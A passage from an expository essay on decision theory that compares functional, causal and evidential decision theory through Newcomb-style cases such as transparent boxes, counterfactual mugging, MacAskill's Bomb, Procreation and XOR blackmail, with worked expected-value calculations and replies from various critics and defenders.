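- two-boxing on "full": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing is far better whatever *q* is. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

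The correct value of *q* is 1. The forecast doesn't depend on what she does when box B is empty, so she may as well take the $1,000. She averages $990,010, which is $10 more than in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she doesn't take box A even when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this small improvement as desirable, because an optimal theory of rationality should do better with more information.

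The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case doesn't match their calculation. It gives the expected value under the intervention do(FDT(P, G, full) = *a*), but also conditions on the agent seeing a full box. Taken literally, this condition removes every scenario in which box B is empty. Two-boxing is then worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so an FDT agent would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Neither their general definition of FDT nor their arithmetic includes this condition, so it looks like a slip.

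The slip is instructive because FDT's recommendation depends entirely on leaving the condition out. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the point in general. To act as she would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose her decision rule instead of her single decision and stop conditioning on what she observes.

### A branch that conflicts with what she sees

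An FDT agent that sees $1,000,000 therefore evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a situation in which the money is probably not there. This is a contradictory branch, one that conflicts with the agent's observations, the problem's stipulations, or logic.

Schwarz thinks it is plainly rational to take both boxes, and objects that FDT can judge an act by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. The agent can take two full boxes only if box B is full, but in the two-boxing branch it is empty 99% of the time. In ordinary English, "if she did *a*, she would do *a*" is trivially true, so FDT can't be evaluating acts by what would happen if she did them. Joyce's theorem about expected utility also assumes that an act is certain on the supposition that the agent performs it, but in FDT, supposing that the function returns an act can make it unlikely that she performs it.

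Schwarz recommends that defenders of FDT talk only about what would happen if the agent's function had a different output, and not about what would happen if she acted differently. This seems right, and it makes the branch easier to assess. In the branch, the function returns two-boxing for "full", the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, and the agent sees an empty box. This sequence is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if we add the full box from the actual situation.

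Yudkowsky and Soares compare such branches to notes on scratch paper, which help the agent choose but are not among her beliefs. She never doubts that the box in front of her is full. It is still mathematically impossible for the function to give a different output. Kocurek's variable reading avoids this problem, since she could have used another function, but even then the branch conflicts with what she sees.

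A branch can be coherent and still be the wrong one to consult. Imagine 10,000 agents who would take one box on seeing both full, and another 10,000 who would take both. All of them take both boxes if box B is empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, we should expect the following:

| | See a full box B | See an empty box B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one | 9,900 agents get $1,000,000 | 100 agents get $1,000 | $990,010 |
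| Would take both | 100 agents get $1,001,000 | 9,900 agents get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Defenders of FDT compare the average payoffs. Causal theorists compare only the agents who see a full box, and among them the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. Both sides can accept these figures. Schwarz concludes that which theory's followers do better depends on how we measure success. A causal theorist can add that the agent knows which column she is in. A defender of FDT will answer that the way two-boxers would respond to a full box is the reason so few of them see one.

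### When the predictor cannot be wrong

If the predictor is perfect, nobody who would take both boxes on seeing them full ever sees them full. So when the CDT agent considers taking both and assumes the box stays full, she too contradicts the problem, because she imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. The FDT agent assumes the predictor is right and imagines that the full box in front of her is empty.

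If an EDT agent is certain that the predictor is perfect and sees a full box, her probability of taking both boxes is zero, so she can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it ignores options with zero probability, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. But if she allows even a tiny chance that the predictor is wrong, and some chance that she will take both boxes, EDT recommends taking both.

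*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* raises a problem with asking whether a hitchhiker who never pays is acting rationally in the city. A perfect driver would never have taken her there, so the question assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows. A very small error rate avoids this. If the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000 and, when it is 1, gives the hitchhiker a lift whether or not she will pay, a few people who won't pay will reach the city, and we can ask how they fare.

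It is also unclear what a driver with perfect foresight predicts about a hitchhiker who will never reach the city. The reference entry *Perfect Predictor* describes one proposal, that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an input representing being in the city. A program can process a false report that it is in the city, and a person could respond to a convincing illusion. This proposal suits FDT well because, in the transparent-box problem, the agent's function has an output for the input "full" whether or not she ever sees a full box.

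A comment on *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* treats a perfect predictor as equivalent to the agent, and so as another place where she is located. If so, receiving the input "full" doesn't guarantee a real full box, because the input may be part of the predictor's working out of her response. Neal's argument that a CDT agent should one-box if she might be the predictor's simulation would then apply here too, even though she seems to see the $1,000,000.

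The problem also depends on how the predictor's rule is worded. In Schwarz's version, the predictor fills box B if she forecasts that the participant will one-box, but the description doesn't specify whether the participant would be seeing a full box or an empty one. If the participant would take one box when B is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true. If she would do the reverse, either forecast would be false, so no one could predict her perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule avoids both problems because it depends only on what she would do if she saw a full box.

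### The argument from precommitment

CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to leave box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had done so. An FDT agent doesn't need to bind itself beforehand, which takes foresight and may cost money.

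Yudkowsky illustrates the waste with the ordinary Newcomb problem. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind. If she unexpectedly gets the chance later, she will pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. Her goals haven't changed, but once she is in front of the boxes, she prefers to take box A as well.

The standard reply is that a disposition worth having can lead to irrational acts. In Parfit's example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The robber will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. He begs the robber to go on hurting him, and since threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and reversing its effects while the robber was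 in the house would have been irrational. But what the man did under its influence was still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

James Joyce defends two-boxing similarly in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel, a two-boxer, admits that she would be richer if she were a one-boxer like Irene, and wishes she were. But Joyce argues that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

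The robbery refutes the general principle that it can't be irrational to act on a motive it is rational to acquire and keep. It is less effective against the narrower principle that an act is rational when predictions of that act produce the benefit. The drugged man's ravings are part of a state that protects him, but the robber's decision to leave doesn't depend on predicting any particular thing the man would say. The predictor fills box B because it predicts the very act whose rationality is in dispute. Someone could therefore accept Parfit's verdict on the robbery and still hold the narrower principle.

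Parfit has another argument that does not depend on the drug. Suppose we were all as bad at lying as the man in the desert. Under the theory that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you, we should then make ourselves believe in an exception, that keeping a costly promise is rational. Parfit denies that this would support the exception. If the theory is true, the exception is false, and if the theory is false, its implications about what we should believe are not evidence for the exception.

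Likewise, before an agent meets a predictor, CDT can recommend that she stop following it. The precommitment argument identifies this as a drawback of CDT, but it doesn't refute CDT or prove that some other theory is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, but they report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational preferences can be inconsistent over time.

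Precommitment also wouldn't turn a CDT agent into an FDT agent. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent who, at 7 a.m., gains the power to rewrite herself. She will arrange to one-box if a predictor scans her brain at 8 a.m., because the rewriting can still affect what the scan finds. But she will arrange to two-box if the scan was at 6 a.m., even though a good enough predictor would have foreseen the rewriting. An FDT agent one-boxes in both cases.

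### The value of looking

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the common economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent violates this principle. She takes only box B if she can't see into it, but takes both boxes if she sees that it is full. If the predictor takes account of whether she will be able to see, she expects $990,000 with a blindfold and $11,000 without one, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

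In this case, the argument counts against EDT but not against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see what is in them, so she gains nothing from a blindfold. A defender of EDT can also question whether the commonplace about information applies. It is most plausible when getting the information has no side effects, but here the predictor responds to how the agent would use it. Even an ordinary negotiator may do better if the other side knows that she hasn't seen certain facts.

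Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more utility. They would also endorse blindfolds and binding commitments if agents needed them to get more utility. The dispute is therefore again about the table of averages, and whether the agent should still care about the column she turned out not to be in.

### Paying for a prize that can no longer come

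In the transparent boxes and in the desert, what the agent sees depends on her decision function. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case where it does not. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of this game, so she could not have committed to a choice in advance, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also assumes that the coin was deterministic, to rule out the possibility that many other versions of her saw it land heads.

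Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying just costs $100. CDT and EDT agents condition on tails and refuse. A UDT agent chooses her policy by her prior and pays. So does an FDT agent who calculates as she did with the transparent boxes, because she sets her function's output for "tails" without conditioning on tails.

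Other versions of logical decision theory can separate the two problems. Yudkowsky points out that the hitchhiker can decide to pay without choosing a whole policy. Even in the city, she can set her function's output for "city", leave all earlier causes as they are, and work forwards. She concludes that if she weren't going to pay, she would have died in the desert. When Omega asks for $100, she refuses by the same method, because she keeps what she has learned about everything her function doesn't affect, including the earlier coin toss. If she instead chose a policy by her prior, she would pay both the driver and Omega.

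Keeping what she has learned can cause trouble with the transparent boxes as well. Suppose an agent is almost certain that she would take both boxes, and then sees that box B is full. She infers that the predictor made a mistake. She holds this fixed and considers what would happen if her output were one-boxing. A mistaken predictor would then have forecast two-boxing and left the box empty. One-boxing therefore looks worse than taking both, so she takes both. With a 99% accurate predictor, this happens only if she was at least about 99% sure beforehand that she would do so. Using the prior throughout avoids the problem, because it keeps the predictor's accuracy at 99% in both branches.

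Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who does so can always choose a policy that responds to each observation as an agent who conditions on it would. An agent who conditions can't follow every policy, so choosing policies can do better and never has to do worse. They trace the idea to several earlier writers, including the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing between whole policies. The argument is sound if we judge the results by the prior. It also commits the agent to following her policy after an unlucky outcome, even if doing so is now fatal, and leads her to refuse some threats that have already been made.

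The advantage is clearer in a symmetric version of Nesov's game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who pays on both results always gains $9,900, and one who refuses on both gets nothing. A CDT agent still refuses, because paying now does not cause Omega to pay the $10,000. This resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the twin plays the role that the agent's response to the other result plays here. The payer does better in the symmetric game however the coin lands, whereas in the original game she is $100 poorer if it lands tails. So someone can find paying irresistible in the symmetric game and still doubt that the agent should pay in the original.

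*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent problem in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice receives a random card, High or Low, which she may reveal. Another player who reasons well about her then estimates the chance that it is High, and she wants the estimate to be low. Suppose she loses $1 if he is certain that the card is High, 25 cents if he thinks the chances are even, and nothing if he is certain that it is Low. When she sees a Low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But she can keep a High card secret only if she would also hide a Low one, because otherwise he can infer from her silence that the card is High. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows her card.

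Not everyone who replied to Nesov thought the prior favours paying. One reader invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either being, the agent assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%.

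Another reader answered that No-mega is irrelevant because, in the problem as stated, Omega has actually appeared. But this answer uses an observation to narrow down the possibilities, and if the agent may take into account that she has met Omega, someone has to explain why she may not also take into account that the coin landed tails. A third reader pressed this point, arguing that she should use either the prior from before she knew whom she would meet or everything she knows now, and that if she uses everything she knows now, paying only loses her money.

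One could stipulate that the relevant prior is the one she would have had after hearing the rules but before the toss. That gives the answer Nesov's calculation suggests, but she never had that prior, because she learned the rules and the result together. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges a related limit, that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

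## Bomb: taking an option that is visibly fatal

An agent who chooses policies by her prior will sometimes pay for a prize she can no longer win. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes Bomb, a case in which choosing this way would kill her. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts, and left a note saying that the forecast was Right and that Left therefore contains a bomb. She has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

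CDT and EDT recommend Right. The agent can see the bomb in Left, so both theories assign probability 1 to its being there, whichever box she is considering. If avoiding this death is worth L dollars to her, Left costs her L and Right costs her $100.

MacAskill reads FDT as recommending Left. If the agent's decision function returned Left, it would also have returned Left in the predictor's simulation. The predictor would then have put no bomb in Left, and she could take that box without paying or dying.

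Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, here 10⁻²⁴, and suppose the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If she sees an empty box instead, she takes it for free under either policy. The two policies have these expected costs:

- Left on seeing a bomb: *e* × L, since she sees one only if the predictor errs
- Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − *e*) × $100, since she sees one unless the predictor errs

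Left is the better policy if *e* × L is less than (1 − *e*) × $100, which is true when L is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If she values her life at $1,000,000, like the agents in the desert and in Damascus, the Left policy costs her 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average.

FDT's policy in Bomb benefits the agent in every situation except the one she is actually in. With the transparent boxes, the policy does benefit her in her actual situation, because she leaves $1,000 behind and gets the $1,000,000 she can see.

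If no sum of money could compensate her for even a tiny risk of burning to death, there is no threshold and FDT recommends Right. But such an agent would also refuse any sum to cook on a gas stove.

One reader of MacAskill's essay suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgment. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and their reluctance has nothing to do with FDT. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy if *e* is below 1/11 (about 9%). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent who sees the fine in Left will still take Left, although Right costs only $100. Many people will still think this is a mistake, so the horror can't be the whole explanation.

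### What the simulated agent saw

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and FDT's recommendation depends on this. Most people would think the sensible policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. If someone follows this policy, either prediction would come true, as could happen in Schwarz's version of the transparent boxes.

A reader of MacAskill's essay works through the possibilities, one of which is that the simulated agent saw an empty box and took it. In that case, a real bomb means that the predictor made a mistake. What the agent does on seeing a bomb did not influence the forecast, so in FDT's graph the arrow to the forecast comes from her function's output for "empty", not for "bomb". Returning Left for "bomb" would only get her killed, so FDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do.

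If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the arrow comes from the output for "bomb", and the earlier calculation applies. With L at $1,000,000, the average costs are:

| Policy | Simulated agent saw an empty box | Simulated agent saw a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left in either case | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars |
| Left if empty, Right if there is a bomb | 10⁻²² dollars | about $100 |

MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the agent in the simulation sees a bomb. A critic can stipulate this, so the ambiguity doesn't answer the objection. But some people who think the agent should obviously take Right may be imagining the version in which FDT also recommends Right.

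The note creates a further difficulty because an agent could resolve to do the opposite of any prediction in it. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) calculates that the predictor's chance of leaving such an agent a truthful note must be below 10⁻²⁴ for the stated error rate to hold.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) describes a rule for the predictor that avoids the problem. The predictor works out how the agent would respond to a bomb and a note announcing a forecast of Right. If the agent would take Right, the predictor leaves both the bomb and the note, and if the agent would take Left, it leaves neither. An agent who would take Left despite the note therefore almost never receives it.

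### Whether the agent could be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that an FDT agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. The essay compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss, with a box in front of her. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because she can't tell how it landed.

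The comparison is imperfect because the chance of being in either room is one half whatever she does, while in Bomb the chance of being the simulation depends on her policy. Suppose she gives equal weight to the simulated agent and the real one. If her policy is Left, the simulated agent sees a bomb and the real one almost never does, so if she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If her policy is Right, both see a bomb, and her chance of being the simulation is about one half. Another reader of MacAskill's essay argues for Left on the grounds that the agent is almost certainly a simulation, but with this weighting, that is true only if her policy is Left.

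Let *s* be her probability of being the simulation, and suppose she cares only about what happens to the real agent. By CDT's calculation, taking Left instead of Right saves $100 if she is the simulation and costs L − $100 if she is real. Left is better only if *s* is above 1 − $100/L, which is 0.9999 when L is $1,000,000. A CDT agent who is sure she will take Left therefore has reason to take Left, and one who is sure she will take Right has reason to take Right, so both options are ratifiable. The possibility of being the simulation was enough to make CDT recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but here it leaves CDT without a unique answer.

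The answer also changes if she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. The simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her, so she should take Right. The reader who distinguished the two simulations points out that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". This reader thinks people plausibly have such values, although the designers of an AI need not give it any. Someone replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The reader conceded having no answer to an agent who points out that she didn't bind herself.

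The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, rejects the whole line of argument because we can stipulate that the simulated agent isn't conscious, and the real agent knows that she is. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that if she could notice this difference and act on it, the simulation would not predict her well.

Both seem partly right. An unconscious simulation could process the sentence "I am conscious, so I am real" and make the same choice she does. She would be right about being real, and the forecast would still depend on her decision function. But then FDT recommends Left even to an agent who knows she is real. The same is true if the predictor studies her brain without simulating anyone, a variant that a reader of the 2025 essay suggests. In these versions, MacAskill's description is accurate, and she takes Left knowing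 she will burn.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses Bomb to support a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if an agent is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would give her, she should choose the act that gives her the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it. One objection is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

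Several readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker to pay her driver once she is in the city. Anyone who agrees with FDT that she should pay must already reject the principle, so it can't persuade them. One reader complained that the principle does little more than judge FDT by CDT's standards. This is not quite fair, since EDT also satisfies it, despite disagreeing with CDT about Newcomb's problem.

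A reader who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* illustrated how following the principle can leave an agent worse off. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it forecast that she would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay after losing makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar if she loses, because paying gains her nothing. The predictor therefore won't pay her if she wins. This is a small version of Nesov's game with Omega, and it divides people in the same way. It shows that an agent would like to be known for breaking the principle, but MacAskill can accept that without agreeing that she should break it.

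### Evaluation by the prior

Demski defends taking Left in comments on MacAskill's essay, where he proposes judging a policy by its expected utility before the agent observes anything. Under Bomb's description, people who would take Left have odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than people who would take Right. He compares objecting that one of them burns to a gambler calling an excellent bet foolish because he lost it, and another reader compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

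Unlike a gambler whose dice have landed, the agent in Bomb can still withdraw, by paying $100. She is more like a passenger with a parachute on a failing plane, who should jump however sensible it was to board. Demski could answer that the agent had such good odds only because she wouldn't withdraw, since the predictor almost always puts a bomb in front of people who would. That explains why the policy was worth having, but MacAskill and Demski disagree about whether she should still follow it after losing, and the comparison with gambling assumes Demski's answer.

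MacAskill also argues that evaluating choices by the prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you find that you prefer hummus. Avocado looked better by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replies that the objection compares single choices instead of policies. Suppose your prior gave a 60% chance that you prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is the kind you prefer and 0 otherwise. By that prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.6 and choosing whichever you turn out to prefer is worth 1. The best policy therefore responds to what you learn, which answers the objection. Choosing a policy by the prior and updating on what you observe recommend different choices only when your response to one observation affects what happens in other possible situations, as it does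 when someone predicts that response.

Demski adds that defining the best policy requires nothing exotic. We can describe Bomb as a one-player game with chance moves, in which FDT recommends the strategy with the highest expected payoff. We get CDT's recommendation if we also require the strategy to be best from every later point in the game. MacAskill thinks a rational agent must meet this requirement, so describing the problem as a game shows exactly where the disagreement lies but doesn't resolve it.

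### How anyone comes to face the bomb

Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He would judge decision theories by how their followers fare when the construction is carried out. Bomb's construction includes the simulation, the rule for placing the bomb and the rare errors. Starting the story with the bomb already in the box leaves most of this out of the comparison.

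Some decision problems cannot arise if the agent follows certain theories. With a perfect predictor, for example, no one who would take Left could ever find a bomb there. Demski sees it as a possible advantage of a theory that its followers can rule out some bad situations. He refers to *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. One participant suggests that such problems are underspecified, and that game theorists would solve them correctly given a fuller specification. On this view, FDT may be a way of clarifying ambiguous games.

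Schwarz, replying to a reader who defended FDT on similar grounds, proposes the opposite test, which compares the results each theory gives across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, because each comparison starts after the predictor has acted. Schwarz admits having no proof that this is the right test.

Demanding a construction helps clarify what a problem is. For instance, it shows that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. But a complete construction only supplies a prior, and Schwarz can accept every detail of the construction and still deny that the agent should choose by that prior once she sees the bomb.

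Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, so that FDT agents lose out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that they lose only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent about which problem she is in. If she knows that this predictor may be simulating her, FDT recommends two-boxing, and she wins the money. If we allow deception, we can also imagine a predictor who rewards one-boxers in the same way, and the essay proposes giving the two cases equal weight so that they cancel out. A critic could reject that assumption of equal weight. Deception matters in Bomb too, because a simulated agent may see a bomb that nobody has really placed. By the essay's standard, Bomb is a fair test only if the agent knows that she may be in such a simulation.

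*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) emphasises that anyone who would take Left rarely faces the bomb. A reader of that essay goes further and calls the situation "almost completely not real". We can ask how someone would react to a green sky, and a predictor could act on the answer, even though the sky never turns green. Similarly, a disposition to take Left on seeing a bomb can keep the box empty without the agent ever seeing one.

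This explains how a choice in a situation that never arises can matter, but it is a weak reply to MacAskill. His predictor can make mistakes, so someone who would take Left can face the bomb. In that case, as Bentham's Bulldog puts it, "The bomb is in the box," and taking Left will kill her however rare her situation is.

Another reader argued that an agent in this position should doubt what she has heard about the predictor before she doubts her eyes. Suppose she allows a probability *d* that the predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. With L at $1,000,000, the Left policy then costs about *d* × $500,000 on average, and the Right policy costs about $100. FDT recommends Left only if *d* is below about one in 5,000. Few people could be that confident that a predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion forecasts, so FDT would recommend Right in any realistic case. MacAskill's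 stipulations exclude such doubts, so raising them doesn't answer the objection in principle.

### When the loss is not rare

In Bomb, defenders of FDT can point out that almost none of its followers burn. This reply is not available in other cases. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time forecasts whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking, and wakes you only if it predicts that you would. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if the harm to you of losing it is less than about 99.9% of the value to you of being awake.

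This case is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that you lose a leg instead of $1,000. FDT agents usually wake up and then lose a leg. Nobody gains from the injury and you made no promise, so the moral reasons for paying a rescuer don't apply. A defender of FDT can say that you are awake only because you are someone who would give up the leg. Bentham's Bulldog replies that you are already awake, and keeping your leg won't change that.

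Schwarz's Procreation case doesn't need a predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that you wouldn't exist, and you would much rather exist miserably than not at all.

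Suppose a happy life without children is worth 10 to you, a miserable life with children 2, and never existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 90% chance that you wouldn't exist. Then under FDT, having children is worth 2 and not having them is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so FDT recommends having them. Under CDT, your existence is settled, so you compare 10 with 2 and don't have children.

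A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the story requires an infinite line of ancestors. Your father faced exactly the same choice only if his own father had also followed FDT in the same situation, and so on. If the line began with someone whose father had not done so, that person would have chosen to stay childless, and none of the later generations would exist. Schwarz replied that you only need to think it likely, not certain, that your father was in your position. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents then do better than CDT agents.

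The regress does expose a gap in the case, because a father who believed something different about his own father had different inputs to his decision function from yours. FDT links the two choices only if both count as outputs of the same function for the same input, and as with nearly identical twins, nobody has worked out how similar two decisions must be to count. If they do count, Procreation is harder for FDT than Bomb in one respect, because everyone in the family who follows FDT is miserable, whereas the death in Bomb is a rare accident. You also couldn't have committed in advance to having children, because your father made his choice before you were born.

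### Commitments and games

One response is to give up the claim that taking Left is rational, and treat logical decision theory as a theory of which irrational acts are worth committing to, rather than of which acts are rational. Nearly everyone agrees that it can be wise to bind yourself in advance. You could therefore resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You would then make the same choices as an FDT agent, including taking Left, and could still agree with MacAskill that Left is irrational when the time comes.

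This is close to Parfit's "rational irrationality", and it removes much of the disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction between useful dispositions and rational acts, and complains that FDT's supporters present a theory of useful dispositions as a rival to CDT. A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because a rational algorithm can produce an irrational act.

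But the general resolution is less obviously wise than an ordinary commitment. By CDT's standards, a commitment made after the prediction gains you nothing, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If the simulation ran before you made your resolution, the resolution did not cause the box to be any safer, and keeping it will kill you. To cover this case, you would have to commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, and only someone already persuaded by FDT's reasoning has a reason to do that. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution in front of a live bomb is a separate, psychological question.

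*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* keeps FDT's aim but replaces its impossible suppositions with a search for processes in the world that match the agent's own decision-making once she translates their inputs and outputs. She starts with the act that CDT recommends, then looks for matches by comparing code, trying many inputs, or testing a predictor in randomised trials. For each likely match, she works out which policy would be best if the match were real, and allows for the chance that it isn't. She adopts that policy only if it has a higher expected utility than CDT's act. She can ignore any supposed match with the US economy unless she has evidence for it and could gain by acting on it.

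The essay also compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. Once in a trillion trillion times, he misjudges a company that would refuse, and it loses its data because of a policy that otherwise protects it. The essay sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and says that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is correct.

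The expected losses have the same structure in both cases, but the company's refusal serves a purpose that refusal in Bomb does not. People may admire the company because its refusal discourages other criminals or denies this one his profit. Refusal can do neither in Bomb, because MacAskill's agent will never face another prediction and the predictor is dead.

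## Blackmail by a predictor

A company that refuses to pay ransoms gains from refusing only if criminals foresee the refusal and don't target it. Soares and Fallenstein devised two blackmail problems that help separate this benefit from other reasons to refuse. In XOR blackmail, the predictor can't affect the loss the victim fears, and CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer causes the loss, and CDT recommends paying.

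### A letter about termites

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who never errs finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter states that exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means "exactly one of these".) The predictor sends the letter if and only if this statement is true. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

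Suppose that one house in ten has termites:

| | House has termites | House has no termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

Owners who would pay have termites as often as owners who would not. Being willing to pay changes only which houses get the letter, and it costs an owner $900 on average.

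An EDT agent pays anyway. Given the letter, paying implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence, which let an EDT agent smoke, doesn't help her here, because the predictor's rule for sending letters links paying to having no termites, and knowing her own inclinations doesn't weaken that link.

The stakes are higher in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher who writes to it wants $100 million. The expected cost of the scandal is $600,000, but an EDT agent would pay $100 million whenever there was no scandal, an average of $99.6 million.

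In MIRI's dialogue, Soares's correspondent suggests that refusing is the best policy at the start, but that paying is best once the letter has come. In the table, payers who receive a letter do lose only $1,000 each, while refusers who receive one lose $1,000,000. Soares answers that paying just wastes $1,000, because it has no effect on the termites, whatever the agent has learned. This seems right, since payers with letters lose less only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are free of termites and to refusers when their houses are infested.

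Causal theorists need to be careful here, because in the transparent-box problem they also compared only agents who had seen the same thing. They can defend that comparison because an agent who sees into box B knows what it contains, whereas an agent can't tell from the letter alone whether the house has termites.

Soares suspects that a predictor with 51% accuracy could successfully blackmail an EDT agent if termites cost much more than the payment, and with the figures above it can. An EDT agent who holds the letter thinks termites are 10.37% likely if she refuses and 9.65% likely if she pays. That difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so she pays the $1,000.

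### What would have happened if she had paid

A CDT agent refuses because her act doesn't affect the termites. Whatever probability she gives them, paying leaves her $1,000 poorer.

An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function for the input "letter". This changes whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, her two policies cost:

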